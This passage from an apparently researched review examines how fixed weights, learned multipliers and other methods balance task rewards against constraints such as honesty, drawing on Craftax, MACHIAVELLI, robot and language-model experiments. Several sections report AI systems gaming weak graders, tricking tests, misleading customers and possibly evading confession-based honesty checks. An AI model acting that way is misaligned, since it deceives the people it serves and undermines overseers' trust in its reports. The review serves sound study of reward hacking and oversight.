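*Conflict-averse gradient descent* adds a correction of limited length to the original step, chosen to help whichever objective would improve least. If the correction can be 40% as long as the original step, the new direction is about (0.81, 0.45), which improves sales at a rate of 0.81 and honesty at 0.29. Chen and colleagues found that in language models this correction could favour the lightly weighted objective too much. Their method, RACO, therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight, then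 rescales the correction to full length.

RACO provably converges to a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where no small change improves the weighted total. Its correction shrinks to zero as training approaches such a point. RACO therefore improves the path training takes without changing what counts as an end point, and it doesn't enforce a constraint whose weight is below break-even.

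The better path may still matter in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise posts, with a weight of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on brevity, only RACO, of three methods, improved both. On a safety dataset with a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness, a judge model preferred RACO's answers to those of two rival methods between 53% and 77% of the time, across four models. The judge prioritised harmlessness, so this is some evidence that a lightly weighted constraint can benefit from RACO, although 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

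*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses conflicts among the constraints themselves. A self-driving car, for example, might have limits on collisions, leaving its lane and driving too slowly. The paper's method, GradS, goes through the constraints in random order and drops any whose gradient nearly duplicates or strongly opposes one already kept. It then picks one of the remaining gradients at random for the update. In one task where the ordinary method had been too cautious, GradS raised reward from 137 to 221, but the worst constraint value rose from 0.61 to 1.04 times its limit. Dropping constraints also adds an error term to the convergence bound, and further training does not remove that term. GradS leaves conflicts between the task and the constraints to the multipliers.

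### Constrained training of language models

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues made an early attempt to use learned multipliers with language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). A grader's score tracks quality only up to some point, after which raising it makes the text worse. They estimated this point for two graders of GPT-2's dialogue and used the estimates as thresholds. They then trained the model to reach both thresholds while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. One version also pushed a score back down if it passed its threshold.

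To find the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues needed a better measure of quality than the graders themselves, and they used an average of other text metrics in place of human ratings. They also cite a convergence result for averaged policies in which the bound on violations shrinks with the fourth root of the number of iterations, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

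Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, avoid changing the policy and the multiplier at the same time. Their method trains the model to completion at the current multiplier, adjusts the multiplier, and trains again. The theory makes these main assumptions:

- Some setting of the network meets every limit with room to spare.
- The network can imitate any policy to within an error ν.
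- Near the best multiplier, the optimal penalised reward is a sufficiently curved function of the multiplier.

The error in the best achievable value is then at most proportional to ν, but the error in the multiplier can be proportional to √ν. In the KL-penalised example above, with rewards bounded by 1 and ν = 0.01, the first bound is about 0.014 and the second is about 0.12, which is large compared with the correct multiplier of 0.31. The theory also assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for its multiplier, which nobody can verify for a large network.

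Li and colleagues address the cycling with an *optimistic* method, which predicts the next policy and multiplier and uses those predictions to correct the actual updates. They prove that the final policy, not just the average, converges to the optimum if some policy meets every limit with room to spare, rewards are bounded, and the reference model gives every answer some minimum probability. This result treats the policy as a freely adjustable table of probabilities. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The constraints are still averages over prompts, as in Safe RLHF and Constrained GRPO.

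### Rewarding honesty separately

In the methods so far, honesty and the task compete within the same answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate them. After its main answer, the model writes a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. An assistant that lied to make a sale would keep the reward for the sale and could earn more by admitting the lie.

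In this report's terms, lying in the confession gains no task reward, so honesty doesn't need a large weight, but it does need a grader that favours true confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessions are easier to grade than the task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then maximises the task reward. Even if a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. A true confession can point to the exact line of code that tricked the tests, which makes it easy to check.

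OpenAI tested this by training GPT-5 Thinking with a weak grader for both outputs. Asked to write sentences of specified lengths, the model learned to fool the grader by labelling sentences with false word counts. The grader became less accurate on the main answers during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures. Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher.

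This is promising evidence from small-scale training. The argument weakens if a model can predict which false confessions will succeed, because a claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the original answer. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may not report problems that nobody thought to ask about. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same network weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory reduce task performance. It instead proposes putting the honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

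OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The sales assistant might report every lie to the company and still keep lying. The company could use the reports to find and fix the problem, but penalising the assistant for what it confessed would give it an incentive to stop confessing.

### When the measure of violations is wrong

A learned multiplier can partly correct for a grader that misses lies at random. If the grader detects one lie in ten and a lie gains 0.2, a Lagrangian method would keep raising λ until it reached 2, where the expected penalty per lie equals the gain. But when the measured rate of lying is at the 1% limit, the true rate is 10%.

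If the grader never detects lies about rival products, the measured violation rate can be zero even when the assistant lies constantly, and λ then falls to zero as if the constraint were satisfied. CPO fails in the same way because it predicts violations from the same measurements. A violation budget also fails because undetected lies never reduce its count.

False alarms cause a different failure. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations and the limit is 1%. If the assistant can't reduce those flags, λ rises by at least 0.005 per round with α = 0.5. After 200 rounds it is at least 1, the value of a sale, and it keeps rising. The assistant may then learn to avoid whatever triggers the flags, perhaps by saying nothing about the products. CPO could get stuck taking recovery steps, which ignore sales. With a fixed *w* of 0.25, the same false alarms would subtract an average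 of 0.005 points per conversation.

### The case for a fixed weight

Fixed weights have an advantage when a limit is impossible to meet or the grader flags violations that didn't occur, because a mistaken penalty can't grow. They also keep the reward stable during training and avoid the cycling that a moving multiplier can cause.

A fixed weight also makes sense when the developer knows how much harm a violation does, because they can set *w* equal to that harm. The multiplier that enforces a 1% limit could be far higher or lower than the harm.

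When the limit on lying is zero and the developer knows the largest possible gain from lying, a learned multiplier adds little, because any fixed weight above that gain is enough. A developer who does not know this gain could set a minimum weight from the best available estimate and let the algorithm raise the weight if violations persist. The minimum would keep some penalty in place during long periods of good behaviour, when an ordinary multiplier can fall to zero.

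## Experiments with agents in games and simulators

The survival game Craftax provides the most direct test of whether a constraint's weight has to exceed the gain from breaking it. An agent in Craftax gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive, and it scores points for doing so. Singh and colleagues trained agents there in 183 runs of a billion steps each, under three ethical rules:

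- The agent must not kill passive creatures such as cows. They are easy food, but the agent can also grow plants.
- The agent must not harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode.
- The agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

Since each violation carries a penalty of 10 points before weighting, a weight of 0.1 charges the agent 1 point.

In a simulator, two agents can differ only in this weight, so any difference between them beyond chance is an effect of the weight. The simulator also keeps track of every creature, so the detector misses almost no kills. Language models in use differ in more than this weight, and their graders may miss many lies. Game agents also usually start as untrained networks, whereas a language model starts with habits from its earlier training. These experiments therefore show the effect of the weight when the grader catches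 nearly every violation and the agent has no earlier habits.

### What a kill is worth

Singh and colleagues estimate that killing a passive creature adds about 2.5 points to the agent's return, its total game score for the episode. By the break-even rule, the agent should still do much of the killing with a 1-point penalty but stop with a 10-point penalty.

| Training | Charge per kill | Return | Episodes with a kill | Kills per episode (estimate) |
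|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 37.1 | 95% | 2.4 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 1 | 35.3 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Full penalty | 10 | 31.8 | 1% | 0.01 |

The last column multiplies the measured rate of kills per step by the average length of an episode, which was about 330 steps.

Both predictions hold. The remaining 1% at the full penalty is unsurprising, because the trained policies still choose their actions partly at random.

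The 1-point charge had little effect on the share of episodes with a kill, but it cut the number of kills per episode by more than half, even though the average gain from a kill was 2.5 points. The likely reason is that some kills are worth much more than others. The charge removed about 1.4 kills per episode and lowered the return by 1.8 points, or roughly 1.3 points per kill. Removing the last kill lowered the return by another 3.5 points. So the agents gave up the less valuable kills and kept the most valuable one, presumably because an agent that has just eaten gains little from a second cow. Under the rule, every kill the charge removed should have been worth less than 1 point. The estimate of 1.3 is higher, but with only three runs per setting, differences in return are uncertain by a point or more.

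A weight of 0.3 would be a better test, since a 3-point penalty is enough to deter an agent from the average kill but perhaps not from the most valuable one. Singh and colleagues trained agents with this weight, but the paper's tables list only the result for 0.1.

Setting the penalty too high did little harm. The strictest weights lowered the return to about 31, less than a point below the result for the full penalty. Agents whose training episodes also ended early, at either the first or the fourth kill, scored about the same as agents that only received the penalty. This result probably depends on the game. Even under a very high penalty, an agent that never kills can still live well by farming.

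The same weight can be nearly large enough for one rule and far too small for another. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points, so a 1-point penalty nearly offsets that gain but offsets less than half the gain from killing a cow. A developer who used a single weight for both rules would need to make it large enough to deter killing cows.

The third rule, against killing distant enemies, did not bind, since even an agent with no penalty almost never broke it. A developer who tested only this rule would have found that weights of 0.1 and zero both worked perfectly. Low violation rates are therefore weak evidence that a small weight works, unless the developer also knows how often an unpenalised agent breaks the rule. The rule was also crude, since it counted killing a distant archer as an unprovoked attack even if the archer was shooting.

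### Average episodes and worst episodes

Singh and colleagues were mainly interested in how violations are spread across episodes. They compared the fixed weights with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty to meet a limit on the average number of violations, and with a method that gives each episode its own limit.

With a budget of one kill, the per-episode method deducts 1 point for the first kill. A second kill cancels nearly all the credit for the episode's game score, which is usually more than 30 points. As in Sauté RL, the agent sees its running totals, so it can tell when it has used up its budget.

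On average return and average violations, the methods were indistinguishable. This fits the proof by Paternain and colleagues that weights and limits on averages trace out the same trade-off. The worst episodes did differ:

| Method | Return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
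| Lagrangian, limit of 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, and the Lagrangian agent was never trained to stay within one kill in every episode. The difference from the fixed weight is much larger, but part of it arises because the fixed-weight agent killed about twice as often as the Lagrangian agent, and an agent that kills more often will usually have worse bad episodes too. Those extra kills also earned it a higher return, which is why Singh and colleagues regard the comparison as generous to the fixed weight. A fairer comparison is with another fixed-weight agent that had a return of 32.9 and so presumably killed less. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.18 kills, which is still above the per-episode agent's 1.04 but much closer to it.

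The researchers also checked whether the running totals alone explained the result. They gave the totals to an agent trained on an ordinary weighted sum, and its worst episodes were still like those of other weighted-sum agents. This suggests that the result came from the budget rather than the extra information.

Raising the budget from one kill to two and then four did not increase the return (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), while kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 2.10. With a budget of four, an agent loses 1 point for each of its first four kills, as it would under a fixed weight of 0.1. Its worst tenth was accordingly similar (2.10 kills against 2.20), but its return was about 2 points lower. Singh and colleagues conclude that the per-episode guarantee does not reduce the return. The comparison with the fixed weight suggests that the training method may reduce it somewhat, though with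 three runs each the difference could be chance.

The gap between the two agents was wider under the wood rule. At a similar return, the per-episode agent exceeded the quota by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. This is a weaker test of the budget, because a penalty of 1 point nearly cancelled the gain of 1.1 and left the agent little reason to use its allowance.

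An average is a reasonable target for the sales assistant if telling one small lie to each of ten customers is as bad as telling ten to the same customer. If the tenth lie to the same customer does more harm than the first, the developer needs to look at whole conversations.

### Underweighted objectives and larger models

The Craftax agents all had networks of the same size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied network size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward.

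Four of the nine flaws were constraints or secondary aims with too little weight:

| Task | Underweighted term | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, with a sudden shift |
| COVID-19 | Health costs | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No |

The other five rewards measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the problem. Four of them led to worse results as networks grew. One reward used average speed in place of average commuting time. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop the merging cars, which kept highway traffic fast and left those passengers stuck.

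Underweighting therefore did less damage than other mistakes, at least in this small sample. In the COVID-19 task, putting too little weight on health did not make larger networks worse, but giving no weight to the political cost of restrictions did. The larger network imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average but would have been politically costly. This comparison is only suggestive because the two cases involve different terms. The paper also does not print the numerical weights, so readers can't compare them with the break-even weights.

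The break-even rule would predict the sudden shift in lane changes if larger networks gain more from changing lanes and, at some size, that gain exceeds the penalty. Pan and colleagues did not measure the gain, so this is only a possible explanation.

The three results marked "No" are also less reassuring than they look. For Riverraid, Pan and colleagues separately varied the length of training. The true reward was for surviving as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the training reward put too little weight on smoothness. The two rewards were positively correlated at first, but further training lowered the true reward. So an objective that had looked safe as networks grew became unsafe with longer training, much as assistant B's lying fell at first and later took over.

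The traffic results raise a similar doubt. One of the researchers labelled the trained policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous cases. For the two misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 labelled policies were problematic, even though the other analysis marked one of these rewards as safe. Both findings can be right, because policies of every size may neglect a constraint without the larger ones neglecting it more. The labels were also relative to other policies for the same task, so they don't measure how serious the neglect was.

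Pan and colleagues also checked whether the bad cases were those in which the training reward and the true reward were only weakly correlated. In most cases, the two rewards remained positively correlated across repeated runs of the trained policy, even when the true reward had fallen. A developer who saw this correlation in the logs could wrongly conclude that the training reward was good enough.

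Comparing a new policy with a smaller, trusted one worked better for the underweighted traffic objectives. A detector based on the average difference in their actions ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector did much worse on some other flaws, and it requires a trusted policy.

### Searching for a good weight

In Craftax, any sufficiently large weight worked. Experiments with simulated robots and cars show that this is not typical.

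Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained five walking and swimming robots under a limit on average motor torque. They tried fixed penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100. Weights of 0.1 or less often gave high rewards and high torque, while weights of 1 or more usually reduced both torque and reward. No weight suited all five robots. This matches what Tessler and colleagues found with a single weight on similar robots, but here the weights spanned a ten-million-fold range.

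Even a large penalty weight did not guarantee that torque stayed low. On the HalfCheetah robot, agents with weights of 1 or more cut their torque quickly, but it rose again as they learned to run. Hu and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which keeps a population of networks, copies and mutates those with the highest task reward, and trains a separate learner on the experience of the whole population. The penalty applied only to the learner, so most of the learner's data came from networks selected for speed alone.

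This makes the study a poor test of ordinary gradient training, but the problem could arise elsewhere. A company might penalise its AI sales assistant for lying during training, then release whichever trained version sells the most. Selecting a version by its sales is also a form of optimisation, and the penalty doesn't affect it.

Adjusting the penalty weight automatically did not solve the problem either, and no method met the torque limit on HalfCheetah or another robot, Walker2d. The settings may be part of the reason. The learned weight started at 0.001, and each update changed it by 0.00001 times the excess torque. Average torque can't exceed the limit by more than 0.6 on the scale used, so the weight would have needed more than 16,000 updates to reach 0.1, which was often still too small in the fixed-weight trials. A million steps of training probably allowed far fewer updates. The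 researchers' own method also used torque in selecting networks, and it was the only one to meet the limit on two of the robots, Hopper and Swimmer.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, had the same difficulty with highway driving. Their agent chose when to change lanes and earned reward for staying close to a desired speed. It was supposed to keep right when there was room and to make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of penalty weights. With every combination, the agent either drove fast with many violations or drove slowly with few.

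The weights only partly explain the results, because the penalties applied to every lane change and to all driving outside the right-hand lane, even when the rules allowed it. A large penalty therefore gave the agent an incentive to drive slowly behind a truck. But the researchers also tried 50 combinations of a second kind of penalty, which they added to the training loss only for actual violations, and found the same pattern.

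Their alternative was to remove forbidden actions during learning. *Q-learning* estimates the long-term value of each action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action at the next step. Their version considers only permitted actions at that step. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two roads. The first leads to a reward of 3 through a forbidden area or a reward of 1 by a permitted route, and the second leads to a reward of 2.

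- An unconstrained agent takes the first road and collects 3.
- An agent trained without the constraint, but with a filter that blocks forbidden moves, still takes the first road because it expects 3. It then has to settle for 1.
- An agent trained with the constrained update knows that the first road is worth only 1, so it takes the second and collects 2.

In the driving simulator, the constrained agent drove fast and obeyed all the rules at every step. The agent with only a filter never changed lanes. A company that trained its assistant only on sales and then blocked each lie before it reached the customer might similarly end up with an assistant that keeps leading conversations towards claims it can't make.

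The comparison is limited because all the agents learned from the same fixed set of recorded driving, so they could not try out new behaviour, and the penalised agents had a separate filter for unsafe lane changes. The method also needs a reliable list of forbidden actions at each step. A simulator can produce one by checking for a gap in the next lane, but nobody has a comparable list of misleading sentences.

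### Weights that rise near the limit

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, obtained much better results by changing the weights from moment to moment. They trained a simulated 60-kilogram robot with four legs to walk forward without tilting more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Their method makes a cautious estimate of the tilt from recent episodes. With a single kind of tilt, the weights are

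weight on tilting = (estimated tilt / limit)², up to a maximum of 1

weight on speed = 1 − weight on tilting

At half the limit, speed has a weight of 0.75. The weight falls to 0.19 at nine-tenths of the limit and to zero at the limit. Unlike the Lagrangian method, this rule raises the penalty before the robot reaches the limit.

| Training | Final speed | Tilting during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | About 0.6 m/s | Over 30 degrees |
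| Fixed penalty | About 0.3 m/s | 3 violations in 25,000 steps |
| Ignoring speed whenever the robot is over the limit | About 0.3 m/s | No violations in 25,000 steps |
| Weights that depend on the tilt | 0.6 m/s | 1 violation in 50,000 steps |

A Lagrangian method let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. The single violation in the last row came from random exploration, and it did not recur when the researchers reran the policy without exploration. They found no significant difference in speed between the first and last rows. The speeds may still have differed, but any slowdown was small compared with that from the fixed penalty, which halved the speed.

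The careful robot ended up about as fast as the reckless one, which suggests that tilting had no lasting benefit and that, in principle, a tiny weight would have made level walking the best policy. The fixed penalty had to be larger because the researchers wanted the robot to stay within the limit *throughout* training, and a penalty that strong slowed its progress over the 500 episodes. The experiment is therefore mainly about the course of training. It also illustrates the optimistic intuition described at the start, that a constraint and a task can conflict less than they first appear to.

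Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong state that their analysis assumes the best policy is well inside the limits and small policy changes have small effects. Both assumptions fail for a simulated one-legged hopper, which needs torque to move at all and falls over easily. The method still worked fairly well there. The hopper travelled 20% further and used 57% less torque than with the standard reward, but the method could not rule out falls.

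They also trained a physical version of the four-legged robot from scratch. It completed five trials of up to an hour without falling and reached about 0.3 m/s after 250 episodes, the same speed as the simulated robot at that stage. Constraints during training matter much more for physical robots, since a fall can break the machine. By contrast, when a sales assistant trains on simulated customers, the lies it tells matter mostly because they can become habits.

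### Harmful choices in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, contains 134 text-based games in which the player reads a scene and picks from several actions. Actions that involve deception, killing, stealing and other harms are labeled. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained agents on ten of the games and compared several ways of restraining them. They scored violations on a scale where an agent that picks actions at random scores 100.

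| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained on points, then half steered | 15.6 | 100 |
| Trained on points, then fully steered | 11.9 | 95 |

The penalised agent used a separate model to predict whether an action was harmful, and training lowered the value of actions that the model flagged. This removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level and lowered the agent's score by only 7%, so most of the extra harm seems to have gained the agent very few points. A modest weight helps most in this situation, but the comparison includes only one penalty setting and can't show how small a penalty would have been enough.

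The steered agents had no penalty in training. When they played, a classifier for one kind of harm had half of the influence over each choice in one version and all of it in the other. Steering reduced the harm it targeted. Full steering against deception, for instance, cut it from 142 to 65, compared with 98 for the penalised agent. But the half-steered agent lost almost half its points, and the fully steered one did no better than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method gives better ethical behaviour than a penalty in training. This is true on these measures, but an agent that barely plays the game also has fewer chances to profit from harm. The advantage of steering is that a developer can adjust it without retraining the agent.

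When the researchers used the classifiers to favour harmful actions instead, the penalised agents' rates of deception and killing rose almost to those of the agent trained on points only. They present this as evidence that steering can undo restraint learned in training. The result is less striking than it sounds, because with stronger steering the classifier determines more of the actions and the agent fewer.

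Reducing one harm sometimes increased another. Agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to violence in these games is often a milder wrong. Penalizing a single, easily detected violation during training could have the same effect. If the sales assistant loses points only for false statements, it may learn to mislead customers with true ones.

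## Experiments with language models

Unlike most game agents, a language model has learned behaviors before reinforcement learning begins, and training may weaken or preserve them. The experiments below are harder to interpret than simulator experiments because most of them test only one set of reward weights.

### Accuracy, brevity and clarity

Lu and Jiang's training runs involve competing goals and no ethical limit, but they show in detail how one reward can lose out to others of equal weight. The models practised on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Each answer could earn three rewards of 0 or 1:

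- **Accuracy:** the final answer is correct.
- **Clarity:** the final answer is in a box, and the working has visible steps. A program checks for steps by looking for numbered items or words such as "first" and "then".
- **Conciseness:** the answer is shorter than the average of everything the model has written in training so far. This standard tightens as the answers get shorter.

To separate interference from ordinary instability, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone and then on all three with equal weights:

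| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Clear answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | | 3% | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 89% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 95% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 0% | 2 |
| All three equally | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 99% | 113 |

With all three rewards, accuracy rose to about 50% early in training, then fell as the answers got shorter. Accuracy fell much less when it was the only reward, so most of the loss came from combining the rewards. With only 100 test problems, differences of a few points are unreliable, but this gap is large and the figures are averages over three runs.

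The table also shows that an objective can do well with a weight of zero. Training on accuracy alone made 89% of answers clear. The task itself probably encourages clarity, because an answer has to be in a box to count as correct and a model that works through a problem tends to write out steps.

Accuracy fell in the same way in most of the other models. Lu and Jiang compared ten ways of combining the rewards, including one of their own. They count an objective as subject to interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. Accuracy met this definition in 18 of the 20 runs on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The version that had already learned to follow instructions started at 48% accuracy in mathematics, peaked between 53% and 58%, and ended between 38% and 46% under nearly every method.

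Larger models had the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B started at 50% and fell to 38%, and Ministral 8B started at 74% and fell to 51%. Qwen3-8B was the exception, improving from 31% to 80% on MATH-500.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also showed little interference. Eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, one failed to learn, and only the equal-weights run showed interference, losing 20 points from its peak. When Lu and Jiang repeated the test with GRPO, the equal-weights run on this model showed no interference and ended at 62%. The comparison of methods used a single run for each, so the earlier interference may have been partly due to chance.

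Lu and Jiang explain the escape theoretically. They prove that training on a combined reward converges reliably if the model already gives the best answer a substantial probability, that answer has a high combined score, and the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce each other. Qwen3 may meet these conditions better than Qwen2.5, but checking this on real models would take too much computation, and Lu and Jiang describe the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. The theorem is also about the combined reward, which can rise while one of its components falls.

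Answer length may offer a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B shortened its answers from about 1,900 tokens to 650, which still leaves room for the working, while the other large models shortened theirs to about 100. But this doesn't explain why the Qwen3 models stopped shortening their answers when the others continued.

The results also test the covariance law, which predicted poorly on MATH-500. Fewer than 1% of training prompts had a negative covariance between accuracy and the overall score, yet accuracy fell. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing only a single small update. That can't be the whole explanation, because if every small update raised accuracy, a long series of them would too. The law's assumption that each answer has its own adjustable probability may explain more of the error, since in a real network, learning to be brief on one problem changes the answers to all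 the others. Accuracy may also have held up better on the training problems than on the test problems.

### Varying the weights

In one experiment, Lu and Jiang compared different fixed weights on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The model earned rewards for following the instructions, for writing up to 150 words (a rough stand-in for helpfulness), and for conciseness.

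| Weights: instructions, word count, conciseness | Instructions followed | Word-count reward | Conciseness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 69.3% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 62.6% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 61.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Cutting the weight on instructions by about a quarter lowered compliance by 8 points. Compliance was still about 11 points higher than before training, so an objective with a quarter of the total weight improved even though another had more than half. These results don't show the sudden jump at a break-even weight, perhaps because the prompts contain many different instructions, each with its own break-even weight. The experiments also covered only a narrow range of weights, and the results might be very different at a weight of 0.01.

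The conciseness score rose as its weight fell. The reward compares each answer with the model's own earlier answers, so the same score can correspond to different lengths in different runs, which makes the rise less surprising.

A second test let the weights change during training. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the update falls below a target. On MATH-500, the highest target raised accuracy's share of the total weight from 33% to 74% by the end of training. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, less than halfway to the 53.5% that training on accuracy alone achieved. The remaining quarter of the weight was enough to keep the answers short, at 189 tokens on average. Models in Constrained GRPO's mathematics task reached higher accuracy, though on easier problems.

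COVER could not restore an objective that had collapsed quickly. In a summarising task, one reward measured how much of a reference summary the model's version covered. Coverage fell by nearly half within ten updates and from 0.24 to 0.05 by the end, when summaries were only about four tokens long. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every update, but its share of the total weight had reached only 35% by the tenth. The share later rose to 68%, but by then the model was probably no longer writing summaries long enough to earn the reward. A developer who plans to raise the penalty for lying once lies appear could have the same problem.

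Lu and Jiang trained one model with a reward for harmlessness, but the result provides no evidence about weak constraints because the constraint, as measured, was never binding. The classifier detected toxic language, not help with harmful requests, and it scored the model at 0.999 both before and after training.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) varied the weight on harmlessness by adapting the Lagrangian method to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers trained a separate scoring model on each set of judgments. After three rounds of training, the share of test prompts to which a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers fell from about half to less than 3%.

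For comparison, they also trained models with fixed weights on harm, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to a balance but still did worse than the adaptive weight. This is direct evidence that a small fixed weight on a safety reward can fail in a language model. The weight multiplied the output of a learned scoring model whose scale is arbitrary, so the numbers don't carry over to other systems. The language model was also weak by present standards and started out harmful, so the KL penalty would have helped preserve its harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues' optimistic method and Constrained GRPO, both from 2026, are successors to this approach.

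### A coefficient of 0.001 that worked

A very small coefficient can still have a large effect. In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make plans that obey stated requirements, such as a travel itinerary within a budget. They added a reward for paying attention to the requirements, with a coefficient of 0.001. This reward increased with the difference between the model's output probabilities for the full request and its probabilities for the same request without the requirements.

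On TravelPlanner, a set of realistic travel requests, Qwen3-8B met every requirement in 45.0% of its plans with ordinary training and 56.1% with the extra reward, a difference of about 20 plans out of 180. The gain was smaller on a block-stacking puzzle, where accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.2%.

This supports small constraint weights less strongly than the coefficient suggests. The difference between two sets of probabilities has no upper limit, so multiplying it by 0.001 does not necessarily make it small next to a task reward of 0 or 1. GRPO also does not divide this term, or the KL penalty, by the standard deviation. Most importantly, the task reward already depended on producing a valid plan, so the model had nothing to gain by ignoring the requirements. The sales assistant, by contrast, can win some sales by lying.

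The extra reward also measures how sensitive the model is to the requirements rather than whether it obeys them, so a model that did the exact opposite of what the user asked would score well. The task reward rules this out for travel plans, but the same method could be risky for a constraint that the task reward doesn't check, such as honesty. The main comparison is between training with and without the extra reward, so it doesn't show how the effect depends on the coefficient.

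### Honesty in the instructions but not in the reward

The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest to the sales assistant case. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story. The training signal did not depend on whether they did, so truthfulness had a weight of zero in every run. El and Zou did not vary this weight, so their results only show the outcome at zero.

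For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou measured success by putting the trained model's pitches up against those of the original model, and used GPT-4o to look for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and for figures in the other texts that were not in the source. The results for the version with comments were:

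| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Texts with a problem, before | Texts with a problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

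Problems increased in five of the six rows. In the sixth, Llama invented fewer figures after training, even though its posts became more popular. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The paper's summary gives a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14% is a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Three runs of the detector on the original Llama model gave rates between 1.8% and 2.5%, so a change of this size could be noise. The rise in invented figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, is much too large to be noise.

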